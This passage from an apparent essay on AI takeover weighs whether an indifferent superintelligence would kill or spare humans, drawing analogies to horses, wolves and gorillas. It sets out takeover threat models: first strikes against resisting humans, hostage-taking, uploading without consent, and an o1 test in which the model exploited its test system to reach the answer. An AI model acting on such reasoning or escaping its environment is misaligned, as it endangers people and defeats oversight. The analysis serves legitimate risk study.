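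The textbook examples also assume that each side can refuse to trade and go on living as before. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had this choice. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for the Portuguese to make whatever they were relatively good at, but the dictator would decide what they got for it. A conqueror may also do better without any trade. A contributor to the discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* observes that the theorem shows trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than killing the other side and taking its goods. European colonists traded extensively with Native Americans and took most of their land anyway.

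Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) defends the more hopeful view in *What About The Horses?*. He argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but AI systems will not be perfect substitutes for humans. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and that people will own the AI systems and spend much of the proceeds on things other people make. This is a serious case for optimism about wages in an economy that humans control. In a takeover, though, humans would lose ownership of the AI systems and most other things, and would get new tools only if the AI chose to provide them.

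### What the land could do instead

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. An AI that cared only about output would then have reason to keep a person alive if replacing them took more resources than supporting them. Supporting people takes farmland, which could produce electricity instead of food.

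If solar panels replaced the crops on one person's share of cropland, they might power roughly three to twelve AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. That share is about 0.2 hectares, or 2,000 square metres. The panels might produce 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, for a total of 20 kilowatts. All of these inputs are somewhat uncertain.

FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) gives 0.19 hectares of cropland per person in 2023, down from 0.24 in 2001. This excludes pasture, which covers twice as much land as crops. But much of the cropland produces animal feed and fuel, so a person on a plant-based diet could live on less.

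The solar figure is reasonable but depends on what counts as the site. For *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, Bolinger and Bolinger (2022) used satellite images to measure 736 American solar plants. Their results imply an average output of about 12 or 13 watts per square metre for recent plants with fixed panels, counting only the ground the arrays occupy. At one plant in Nevada, the arrays took up 69% of the site. A study of 719 plants in the western United States, reported by pv magazine (2025), included roads, fences and buffer zones and found an average capacity of 24.7 watts per square metre. Capacity is what panels produce in full sun. If they average a quarter of that, the land yields about 6 watts per square metre. One person's cropland would therefore produce about 11 to 25 kilowatts.

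The number of accelerators depends mostly on the model. The table uses power ratings from the bank MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) and multiplies them by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, as the research group Epoch AI does.

| Nvidia chip | Rated power | With overhead | Number that 20 kW could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.7 kW | 1.75 kW | 11.4 |
| B200 | 1.2 kW | 3.0 kW | 6.7 |
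| B300 | 1.4 kW | 3.5 kW | 5.7 |
| Rubin | 2.3 kW | 5.75 kW | 3.5 |

The overhead may be too generous for newer systems. TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030* puts the power draw of a B200 rack at 120 kilowatts. Such a rack typically holds 72 chips, so 20 kilowatts would run 12 of them before cooling. The land would support fewer Rubin chips than H100s, but that doesn't make it less valuable to an AI, because newer chips do much more work per watt.

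To justify their use of this land, a person would have to be more useful to the AI than several accelerators running day and night. Many people would be that useful today, because AI systems cannot do jobs such as fixing a burst pipe, but hardly anyone would be if AI could do every job and had robots for the physical ones.

But the calculation assumes that land is the scarce resource, which it currently isn't. A single H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, while 0.2 hectares of American cropland costs about $3,000. An AI that was short of chips would have no reason to cover wheat fields with solar panels. It could also start with deserts. FAO counts 4,150 million hectares of land that is neither farm nor forest, including deserts, glaciers and cities, compared with 1,600 million hectares of cropland. Farmland becomes worth taking only when panels and chips are abundant and the easier sites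 are full.

Feeding people could also take much less land. A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to the MIRI essay, and the land that feeds one person could generate about 200 times that much power, because crops are very bad at capturing sunlight. An AI that wanted human workers could grow food in tanks, using electricity to feed microbes. If a twentieth of the electricity ended up as food, one person would need 2 kilowatts, slightly more than an H100 (an old AI chip) uses with its overhead. That would make human labour worth keeping for longer, but a person would still have to be as useful as an H100.

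### Payment from elsewhere

Humans who were of no use to an AI might still survive if someone else rewarded it for sparing the species that built it. An AI that expanded into space could eventually meet other civilisations, and some of these might do so. In some versions of this proposal, they never meet, and the AI spares humans because it predicts that distant civilisations would want it to and expects them to do something it wants in return.

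Soares objects that human survival would then depend on the charity of other civilisations, since humans would contribute nothing to the bargain. Generous civilisations might be rare, and they would have to divide what they could spare among many doomed species. They might also get less than they hoped for, because an AI could scan people's brains, kill the people and keep the scans to sell if a buyer appeared.

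Nobody knows whether other civilisations exist, or what they would reward an AI for doing. The proposal that they might reward it for sparing humans has some force, because a small reward might be enough if sparing humans took very few of the AI's resources. But given the same uncertainty, some civilisations might reward it for doing something much worse.

### Air, water and a mild climate

People protect many animals without meaning to. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out gases that were destroying the ozone layer, largely because more ultraviolet light would give people skin cancer. The agreement also protected plankton and frogs. New York City pays to preserve forests in the Catskill Mountains because they keep its drinking water clean, and the bears and trout there benefit too.

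Humans protect environments that other animals depend on because they need much the same things: breathable air, fresh water, a mild climate and ecosystems that keep soil fertile. Machines need none of these. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, and computers are easier to cool in a cold climate. Chip factories use a great deal of very pure water, but they can purify it themselves, so the source doesn't have to be clean enough for fish to live in.

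Sharing a habitat with humans has not protected animals very well. Wild mammals have declined steeply since the 1850s, while the environment has remained habitable for people. A country can lose its wolves, its bears and most of its butterflies with little effect on its air or harvests. The shared need for a habitat only prevents damage so great that humans could not live with it either. People can flood one valley, but making every valley uninhabitable for squirrels would make them all uninhabitable for people too.

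AI systems would not need breathable air or a livable climate, so these needs would not limit how much they damaged the environment. Their factories could keep working even if they overheated the planet or poisoned the air. This is one way humans could fare worse under AI systems than squirrels do under humans. The damage could greatly reduce humans' chances of survival even if the AI systems never took any land that people lived on.

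An AI that didn't need air itself might still leave it breathable. It might have little industry on Earth, or might move most of it into space, where there is more sunlight and no rust. It might also keep the biosphere intact because it found living things interesting. And as long as it depended on human workers, it would need air that they could breathe. If it stopped needing their labour, that last reason would disappear, so humans could lose the protection of being useful and the protection of a shared need for breathable air at the same time.

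### The advantage of being useless

People keep broiler chickens in crowded sheds because they want cheap meat, but they don't farm sparrows because they want nothing from them. An AI with no use for humans would likewise have no reason to farm them. It might kill them to take their land, but keeping them alive in misery would use resources without benefiting it.

Being useless to AI could make humans worse off than farm animals in survival and numbers, but better off in welfare. People who argue that AI would treat humans worse than humans treat animals often have extinction in mind, and the loss of usefulness supports that argument. It weakens the argument that AI would do to humans what people do to chickens.

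Something similar happened to horses. In the nineteenth century, many city horses wore out after a few years of pulling heavy loads on hard streets. In a 2015 US Department of Agriculture (USDA) survey, most places that kept horses had fewer than ten, mainly for personal use, and 11.4% of the horses were at least 20 years old. A companion USDA report found that the share of old horses had risen and that horses might be living longer. Part of the increase must come from a shortage of young horses, since the main American breed registries recorded less than half as many foals in 2016 as in 2001. Even so, the typical American horse probably has a much easier life than it would have had in 1900, thanks to people who like horses. People often turned the horses they neither needed nor liked into dog food.

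An AI that had no use for human work would generally have no reason to farm people, but it might still want to experiment on them. People experiment on mice largely because mouse bodies resemble human ones, so a drug that helps a mouse might help a person. An AI would not need humans as stand-ins for itself. But it might be curious about them as its only example of an intelligent species that evolved, and studying them could help it predict others. This might require only a few thousand people, but there could be far more victims if the AI experimented on detailed simulations of people and those simulations could feel.

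A flaw in training could also create a use for humans. An AI that valued thanks more than human welfare might keep enormous numbers of people for their thanks. This is the closest parallel to a chicken farm, since the AI would have a reason to breed people, confine them, and change them to produce more. They might be contented, or they might suffer in ways that did not affect their output. This outcome is less likely because programs could generate thanks with fewer resources.

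Finally, an AI might hold humans as bargaining chips, much as thieves steal pet dogs for ransom because owners love their dogs. An AI could threaten to hurt people unless a rival that cared about them gave way. The rival might be another AI, or one of the civilisations that could have traded for human survival. Such threats could lead to deliberate cruelty, which an indifferent AI would otherwise have no motive for. But an AI would need few hostages to make a threat, and it would have to keep them alive while it wanted to bargain.

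## What it would cost an AI to leave humans alive

People leave most beetles alone because they have no use for beetles and killing them takes effort. An AI with no use for humans might leave them alone for the same reason. It would have the whole solar system to work with, and humans take up very little of it. Whether this would protect humans depends on how much the AI would have to give up to leave them alive, and on whether it would give up even a tiny amount for something it did not want.

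### Soares's argument from indifference

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no regard for humans at all would kill everyone, without any ill will. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. For almost any large goal, an AI could achieve more, or achieve it sooner, with more energy.
2. Living matter contains energy, and extracting it takes less energy than it yields.
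3. The sun offers much more. An AI could surround it with solar collectors, forming what engineers call a Dyson sphere, and Earth would then freeze.
4. An indifferent AI would give no weight to the people who died as a result.
5. So it would use both sources of energy, and humans would die.

Soares argues that an AI could exploit the sun and still take the forests, as long as extracting the forests' energy used less energy than it yielded. He is responding to the objection that an AI with the sun and the asteroids to exploit would hardly bother with forests.

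Yudkowsky makes a similar point about money in the MIRI essay on the sun. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and $77 is about the same share of that fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the sun's output. Arnault could easily spare $77, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to give it to you. He would do so only if he wanted to, and he could not fund every possible cause that costs $77. Yudkowsky intends this as a narrow point about causes that don't interest Arnault, so Arnault's charitable giving doesn't refute it.

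Soares also limits his argument to an AI that is wholly indifferent. Within that limit the argument is hard to fault, since an AI that places no value on human survival has no reason to give up anything for it. But people might die even if the AI never encloses the sun. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in a comment under Soares's essay that rapid industrial growth could wreck Earth's climate first. He finds this more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere. Humans would then die, like the squirrels in the flooded valley, because they live where the building takes place.

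### Whether an AI would ever have enough

People want only so much food, which limits how much farmland each person needs. Someone whose income doubles does not eat twice as much, and this has helped animals. In parts of Europe, farmers have abandoned poor land since the middle of the twentieth century, and wolves and bears have returned to some of it. Cropland per person has also fallen worldwide. People's other wants are harder to satisfy, though, and there are far more people than there used to be.

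An AI might always have a use for more computing, whether to run more copies of itself, check its plans again or pursue its goal on a larger scale. *On Eating the Sun* cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that the maximum number of calculations a computer can perform per second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. In principle, then, any matter could become part of a computer, and the sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light years.

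An AI whose only goal was one it could finish, such as proving a theorem, could stop when it was done. Yudkowsky doubts that AIs in general would stop. If one escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. If an AI's goals had a hundred parts, a single part that more energy could always serve a little better would be enough to keep it seeking more. Even a lazy AI might decide that the easiest way to get something done was to build a hard-working successor.

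Yudkowsky also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave its model o1 a hacking exercise, but the computer o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the surrounding test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had that copy output the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes models persistent, but persistence at a task is different from seeking ever more resources. Chess programs, another of Yudkowsky's examples, contest every pawn but stop when the game ends.

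A better reason to expect expansion is that a single AI with no limit to the resources it wants could be enough to cause it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if several AI systems held power and only some of them wanted rapid industrial growth, that growth would happen unless the others made a deal with them or fought them.

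### When an AI would pay

Let c be the cost of sparing humans, as a share of all the resources the AI could ever obtain. Let w be the largest share it would willingly give up to keep them alive. The AI spares humans if

w > c

An AI would give up more to leave humans alive if it cared about them, had a use for them, or expected others to reward it for sparing them. In Soares's argument, the AI would give up nothing, so it kills people even if sparing them would take very few resources. An AI that actively wanted humans gone would give up resources to get rid of them.

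People treat animals in much the same way. A driver who brakes for a squirrel may live in a house built on cleared woodland. The driver cares enough about squirrels to brake for one, but not enough to do without the house.

The size of the solar system can make c very small but not zero, and it does not affect w. Soares, Yudkowsky and Christiano could all accept this rule. They disagree mainly about how likely w is to be above zero.

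### Sunlight and firewood

Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 5.474 million exajoules a year according to Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, whose work *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) discusses. The sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so Earth receives about one part in two billion of its output. An AI that enclosed the sun could spare Earth by leaving a gap in the collectors. If it took the sun apart instead, it could light Earth with lamps using a similar share of the energy.

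Most of that sunlight doesn't directly benefit people. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, need only 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth.

The energy in living matter is small too. All the plants, animals and microbes on Earth have a dry weight of about 1.1 trillion tonnes, and burning them would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight it receives, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts. At that rate, it takes about two days to absorb as much energy as burning all living matter would release.

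Soares said from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. On land, which holds nearly all living matter by weight, the ratio is more like six to eight, fairly close to his figure. Averaged over the whole planet, it is about two.

This fuel holds about as much energy as humanity now uses in 30 years, which could tempt an AI at the start, but an AI that had enclosed the sun would collect that much in about 50 microseconds. People are barely worth gathering as fuel at any stage, because burning all eight billion would release less energy than Earth absorbs from the sun in a minute. This is so despite Yudkowsky's well-known line, quoted by Soares, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

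### Six doublings

Waste heat is a much bigger problem. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) starts from the 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy that humanity used in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air currently trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat has added little to global warming so far.

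Waste heat would matter if industry grew enough. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night. Waste heat equal to 1% of that would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the present greenhouse effect from human activity. Producing that much heat would take 1.2 × 10^15 watts, about 60 times what humanity uses now, and energy use would pass that level after six doublings.

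Balbi and Lingam's model gives the resulting warming as

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + f)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the planet's average temperature, about 288 kelvin, and f is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. When f is 0.01, the warming is about 0.7°C.

This formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground or sea, which absorbs more sunlight. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. At that rate, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause roughly 2°C of warming, on top of any that greenhouse gases had already caused.

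Most people could survive that, but the next few doublings would be far worse. The table shows how many doublings of present energy use would produce each level of warming. The effects in every row but the first come from studies that Balbi and Lingam cite.

| Warming | Likely effect | Doublings, without feedbacks | Doublings, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | Serious damage, but most people could survive | 7.4 | 6.0 |
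| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 42°C | Earth may start to lose its oceans | 12.1 | Fewer |

The last column assumes that each extra watt causes the same amount of warming, which becomes less reliable as the planet gets hotter. But each doubling makes such a large difference that even a large error in the climate model changes the answer by only one or two doublings.

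At present rates of growth in energy use, waste heat is a problem for later centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, as AI's electricity use has recently, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. As *The Kelvin Limit* points out, people would be dead long before that.

An economy run by AI could grow faster still. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could double its output. Each doubling could take about a year with present production methods, or closer to two years without fossil fuels. Six doublings would therefore take about six to twelve years.

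Better technology could greatly shorten this. Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* describes thin solar panels, built to last only a year, that would quickly generate as much energy as it took to make them. With these, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month, and six doublings would take two to six months. Binder cautions that robots and computer chips might take longer to multiply because their supply chains are long and complicated.

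Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power or fossil fuels, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have turned into heat anyway. Panels still add some heat, because they are dark and absorb light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, even perfect panels add heat equal to 30% of the power they supply.

With solar power, however, land would run short. Binder estimates that panels covering all the land on Earth could supply about 6 × 10^15 watts, a little over eight doublings from present energy use, but this assumes much more power per square metre than today's solar farms produce. At the 10 watts per square metre used earlier for those farms, covering all the land would supply only about 1.5 × 10^15 watts, or just over six doublings, and would leave no land for growing wheat. Whatever power source it used, an AI could not keep doubling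 its industry on Earth for long without making the planet uninhabitable for people.

### The price of waiting

To keep Earth habitable, an AI would have to slow its growth there or move it into space. Leaving humans sunlight and firewood would take little from it, so the main drawback of sparing them would be delay.

Even a patient AI would lose something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit closer by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so each year of delay shrinks the reachable space by about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

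In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. By the calculation above, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days, and a billionth to about five and a half years. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect extremely fast AI progress, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, should expect a delay of hours or days.

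Greenblatt reaches a similar figure. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems would eventually control.

Neither of them derives his estimate of the delay, but a rough check is possible. Suppose an AI limits its industry on Earth to a tenth of the size it would otherwise have reached before expanding into space. It then needs about 3.3 doublings elsewhere to make up the difference. If industry doubles every ten days, the delay is about a month. If it doubles once a year, as it would with present methods, the delay is more than three years. The estimate of "under a month" therefore depends on very fast growth or on the AI giving up less industry on Earth. Even with a delay of 3.3 years, though, the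 AI would lose only about six parts in ten billion, so Greenblatt could be wrong about the delay by a factor of 40 and still be right that the loss is under a billionth.

Christiano argues that leaving humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even tiny preferences would determine whether humans lived. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that to preserve nature, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

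An AI's tiny preferences could also count against humans. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and one that just doesn't like people very much. When leaving humans alive and killing them take almost the same resources, a slight dislike could be as decisive as a slight fondness.

### Shelters and uploads

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth habitable. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little motivation to spare humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run their minds on computers (uploading). Nobody knows how to do this, but a superintelligence might work it out.

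| Way of keeping people alive | Greenblatt's rough cost, as a share of long-run resources | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable Earth | Probably under a billionth | Their bodies, their planet and other species |
| Shelters | Less than a habitable Earth | Their bodies |
| Uploads only | About a trillionth, possibly less | Their minds, if uploading preserves them |

Keeping Earth habitable would require an AI to give up the most, because it restricts all industry on the planet. Factories a thousand kilometres from the nearest person would still heat the air that everyone lives in. If people lived in sealed shelters with their own cooling, the AI could do as it liked outside. At the earlier estimate of 2 kilowatts per person to grow food in tanks, feeding eight billion people would take 16 terawatts, about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Air, light and cooling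 would take more power, but the total would still be far less than the sunlight the AI would have to leave for a habitable planet.

Uploaded humans would use even fewer resources because they need no food or air. An AI could also store the scans and run them later, when it had computing power to spare. Similarly, the Frozen Zoo in San Diego keeps cells from more than a thousand kinds of animal in tanks of liquid nitrogen, which take up much less room than the animals' habitats.

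An AI whose w was barely above zero would have good reason to satisfy it with as few resources as possible. Everyone might survive in some sense but lose the sea, every other species and any say in what happened next. Many people would not count being uploaded as surviving. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as killing them unless they would accept it on reflection. Pessimists and optimists may therefore predict the same outcome but disagree about whether to call it extinction.

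### Why a tiny price might still be too high

The figure of one part in a billion applies to an AI that cares as much about the distant future as about next week. An impatient AI that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, more than 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe. Greenblatt considers small motivations unreliable once an AI would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of just over 0.001% a year would bring the loss to one part in a million, and economists commonly assume that people's rates are hundreds of times higher.

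Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, since an AI that wants results soon gains less from a long struggle for power and has more reason to accept a deal with humans. Impatient AIs should therefore be less common among those that take over than among AIs in general. But even a patient AI could lose a lot from a month's delay if it were racing a rival.

An AI might also care slightly about humans and never act on it. People often neglect inexpensive things they mildly want. Windows kill hundreds of millions of birds a year in the United States, and patterned film on the glass prevents many of these deaths at modest cost. Few building owners have anything against birds, but most have never put up the film, less because of its price than because of the trouble of thinking about it.

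Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI. He agrees that people and organisations are very bad at acting on extremely small priorities unrelated to their main work. But AI systems carrying out a huge industrial expansion might be better at it, since they would be planning everything else in detail. They would also find it hard to overlook eight billion people, many of whom would be asking them to stop.

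Soares's more basic objection is that w would probably be zero. He thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He cites the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a superintelligence need not be kind. He also cites the fragility of value, which holds that a goal slightly different from ours could lead to a future with nothing in it that we care about.

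Christiano replies that minds seem to acquire preferences messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI would not care at all. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care, but not one as low as 10%.

The two disagree less than this suggests. In the same discussion, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expects such an AI to replace humans with an edited version, as described earlier, which he counts as killing the originals. So they disagree partly about whether an AI's slight concern would be for the people who actually exist.

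Christiano seems right that zero is a very specific value for w. Current language models have many preferences, some of them about people, and it would be surprising if later models lost all of them. But an AI might care slightly about people without wanting to keep them alive as they are. Evidence from today's models cannot settle either question, because their preferences change even between a school essay and a video script, and nobody has seen what happens to such preferences in a superintelligence.

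### Cheaper than a gorilla

People sometimes give up a good deal to spare animals. Rwanda's mountain gorillas live in a national park of about 160 square kilometres, which is 0.6% of one of the most crowded countries in Africa. The park takes up a much larger share of the land within reach of neighbouring farmers. Worldwide, governments have designated about 17% of all land as protected, though much of it is too high, cold or dry for farmers to have wanted it.

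Sparing animals often means giving up useful land, because people and animals need the same places. Oil palms, for example, grow best in the warm, wet lowlands where orangutans live, and people can't move the plantations off Earth. An AI's industry could do at least as well in space, where its heat wouldn't harm humans. In the long run, an AI could therefore probably spare humans by giving up a much smaller share of its resources than people give up to spare gorillas.

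The international conservation projects described earlier received less than $80 million a year, roughly one or two parts in a million of the world's economic output at the time. Even if an AI gave up only that share of its resources for humans, it would be giving up over a thousand times what Christiano thinks sparing them would require.

During an AI's early growth on Earth, sparing humans would take a larger share of its resources than sparing gorillas takes of ours. Human crops and pasture cover more than a third of the world's land, a far larger share than gorilla habitat covers in Rwanda. Feeding everyone in shelters would use most of the world's present energy supply, but only about 1% of the supply after it had doubled six times. Keeping the planet cool enough for humans would limit the AI's whole economy while it had nowhere else to grow.

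A patient AI that was sure of keeping power could ignore the early sacrifice of leaving humans alive, since it would be a tiny share of everything the AI would ever have. An AI that was impatient, under threat or unable to plan that far ahead might compare the sacrifice with what it had at the time, and the sacrifice would then look very large.

Even if sparing humans later took an AI few resources, humans would benefit only if they survived until then. In nineteenth-century North America, hunters shot passenger pigeons by the million and farmers cleared the forests where they nested. Much of the eastern forest has since grown back on abandoned farmland, but the last passenger pigeon died in 1914.

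## Human resistance and rivalry between AI systems

Unlike passenger pigeons, wolves threatened people. In 1914, the year the last passenger pigeon died, staff at Yellowstone National Park were killing the park's wolves.

Humans could resist an AI, and having built one superintelligence, they might build another to rival it. This could give an AI a reason to kill humans that people rarely have to kill animals, because few animals threaten people and none can organise against humanity or build a rival to it. AI systems could also threaten one another, and humans might then die in a conflict that had little to do with them.

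### The war on wolves

Farmers have killed wolves for centuries because wolves eat livestock. According to the National Park Service's *Sneak Peek*, the killing stayed limited until the mid-1800s, when steel traps and recipes for poison became common. People then wiped out wolves in virtually all of Europe and the continental United States. A few survived in northern Minnesota, where remoteness protected them.

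Killing wolves was US government policy. A federal report from 1920, quoted by the National Wildlife Federation (2011), called for intensive effort "until the last animal is taken". The National Park Service's *History of Wolf Management* counts at least 136 wolves killed in Yellowstone between 1914 and 1926. According to PBS's *Wolf Wars*, bounties of $20 to $50 a wolf continued as late as 1965, and poisoned carcasses left out for wolves also killed eagles, foxes and bears. An AI that set out to eliminate the people who resisted it might likewise kill many people who had not resisted.

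Wolves have since returned to much of their old range. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery* reports about 19,000 in the European Union. *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland* attributes the recovery since the 1970s to legal protection, changes in land use and people moving from the countryside to cities. Wolves in Yellowstone were once "public enemy number one", according to a park biologist quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Yellowstone Is Among the World's Best Places to See Wild Wolves*, but visitors now travel a long way to see them.

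Wolves are as good at killing sheep as they ever were, but most people no longer own sheep, and governments can afford to compensate those who do. As the danger shrank relative to the wealth of the people facing it, they became more tolerant, but only up to a point. In June 2025 the EU ended the wolf's strict protection and allowed regulated killing. An earlier survey of 10,807 EU residents found that people supported the recovery of large carnivores but opposed both hunting them and further growth in their numbers.

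Humans might benefit from a similar change if an AI became so powerful that they no longer threatened it. But Yellowstone has wolves again because people brought 31 from Canada in 1995 and 1996. If an AI controlled the whole Earth and killed everyone on it, no humans would be left elsewhere to rebuild the population.

### Guarding eight billion people

Soares argues that leaving humans alive would be a needless risk for an AI. Even if humans were no match for a superintelligence themselves, they could build another superintelligence that could threaten it. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than securing everything it owned against whatever they might build, or monitoring them closely enough to stop them while they tried to evade detection.

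Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI, replied that guarding humans would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and running them would take little compared with feeding that person. The guards could also look after people's homes and equipment. An advanced AI society would need secure systems everywhere anyway, so guarding humans would only require some more of them.

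The figures used earlier for chips and food support Shulman in the long run. An H100 chip uses 1.75 kilowatts with its overhead, slightly less than the 2 kilowatts it might take to grow one person's food in tanks. If one such chip could run a competent guard, a guard for each of eight billion people would take 14 terawatts. Even ten guards per person would take less than a trillionth of the sun's output. But 14 terawatts is about 70% of the energy humanity uses today, so an AI that had only just taken over could not easily spare it.

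An AI might not need to watch all eight billion people to prevent them from building a rival superintelligence. With present methods, building one takes large data centres and advanced chip factories, so an AI that controlled those would remove most of the danger without harming anyone. People might find a way to build one with less equipment, as Soares could answer, but an AI far ahead of them would probably find the same method first.

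Unlike wolves, people could also surrender to an AI. A farmer who fears for his flock has to fence it, guard it or kill the wolf, because the wolf cannot promise to leave the sheep alone. People can agree to stop fighting, hand over their weapons and accept inspections, and most defeated countries have survived on terms like these. An AI would have to be able to check that people kept their promises, which gets easier as it becomes more capable.

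Shulman's reply therefore greatly lowers the estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing humans, but not to zero. An AI unwilling to give up anything for humans would still have no reason to provide the guards.

### When the gap is small

The threat from humans matters most when an AI is only slightly stronger than they are. It might then win a conflict but lose a great deal, or hold power without being sure of keeping it. Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes that weaker AIs would probably kill more people in a takeover, because they would be less confident of succeeding without doing so. They might also kill people afterwards to protect an incomplete hold on power.

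Fighting wastes resources, so both sides should normally prefer a deal. The philosopher Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, fighting is worth 40% of the total to each side, on average. Any split that gives each side more than 40% is therefore better for both than war.

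But the AI's power is growing. If its chance of winning were 90% next year, fighting would then be worth only 8% to humans, and the AI could demand that they accept little more than that, whatever it had promised the year before. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight now, while it is still worth 40%. The AI can foresee that too and may strike first. Goldstein thinks the danger is greatest when an AI's abilities improve in sudden jumps, because gradual changes leave more time to adjust the bargain.

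*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a simple game in which humans either trust an AI or act against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI stands to gain from a confrontation and both sides know it, the only stable outcome is conflict. But the game doesn't let either side offer a deal, which is how most disputes between human powers end.

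Goldstein also expects wars between humans and AI to be hard to limit. Countries at war sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians, partly because both sides have them to lose. An AI might have neither, so it would gain nothing from a mutual promise to spare them. Goldstein suggests, among other measures, giving AI systems their own territory so that both sides have something of the same kind to protect.

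Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, since models of strategy do not apply to a person stepping on an anthill. People do not make peace with ants or fear a counterattack from them. As the gap in strength grows, an AI loses its main reason to kill humans in self-defence, but humans also lose the protection that Hume thought creatures gained from being able to make the strong feel their resentment.

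Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how quickly that protection disappears. Suppose an AI neither cares about humans nor needs them, and humans require a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. The AI has reason to leave them that much only if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce with all the resources. If they could destroy a fifth, a deal is possible. If the AI's output then grows tenfold while the damage humans can do stays the same, they could destroy only 2% of it, and the AI no longer has reason to leave them their tenth.

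Technology could preserve the deal by reducing what humans need. In Mohseni's formula, making resources ten times as productive in human hands cuts the share of resources they need from 10% to 1%, which is below the 2% that humans can still threaten. Human leverage therefore lasts as long as human productivity keeps up with the AI's output. Human productivity is unlikely to keep up with a superintelligence for long.

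Some people doubt that humans would survive the period when they are a threat to AI. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, argues that people facing something like boiling oceans would fight desperately, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin therefore expects either very few deaths or almost total extinction, and puts the expected death toll after a takeover at around 89% of humanity, while Greenblatt estimates about half.

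Levin compares this with airliner crashes, because about half of the crashes that kill anyone kill everyone on board. The comparison is imperfect because passengers all hit the ground together, whereas people live on every continent and some would stop fighting long before others. Levin is right that people would resist rather than wait for the seas to boil. But the argument is weaker for an AI that could disarm people without killing them, because it could accept their surrender.

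### What a month costs in a race

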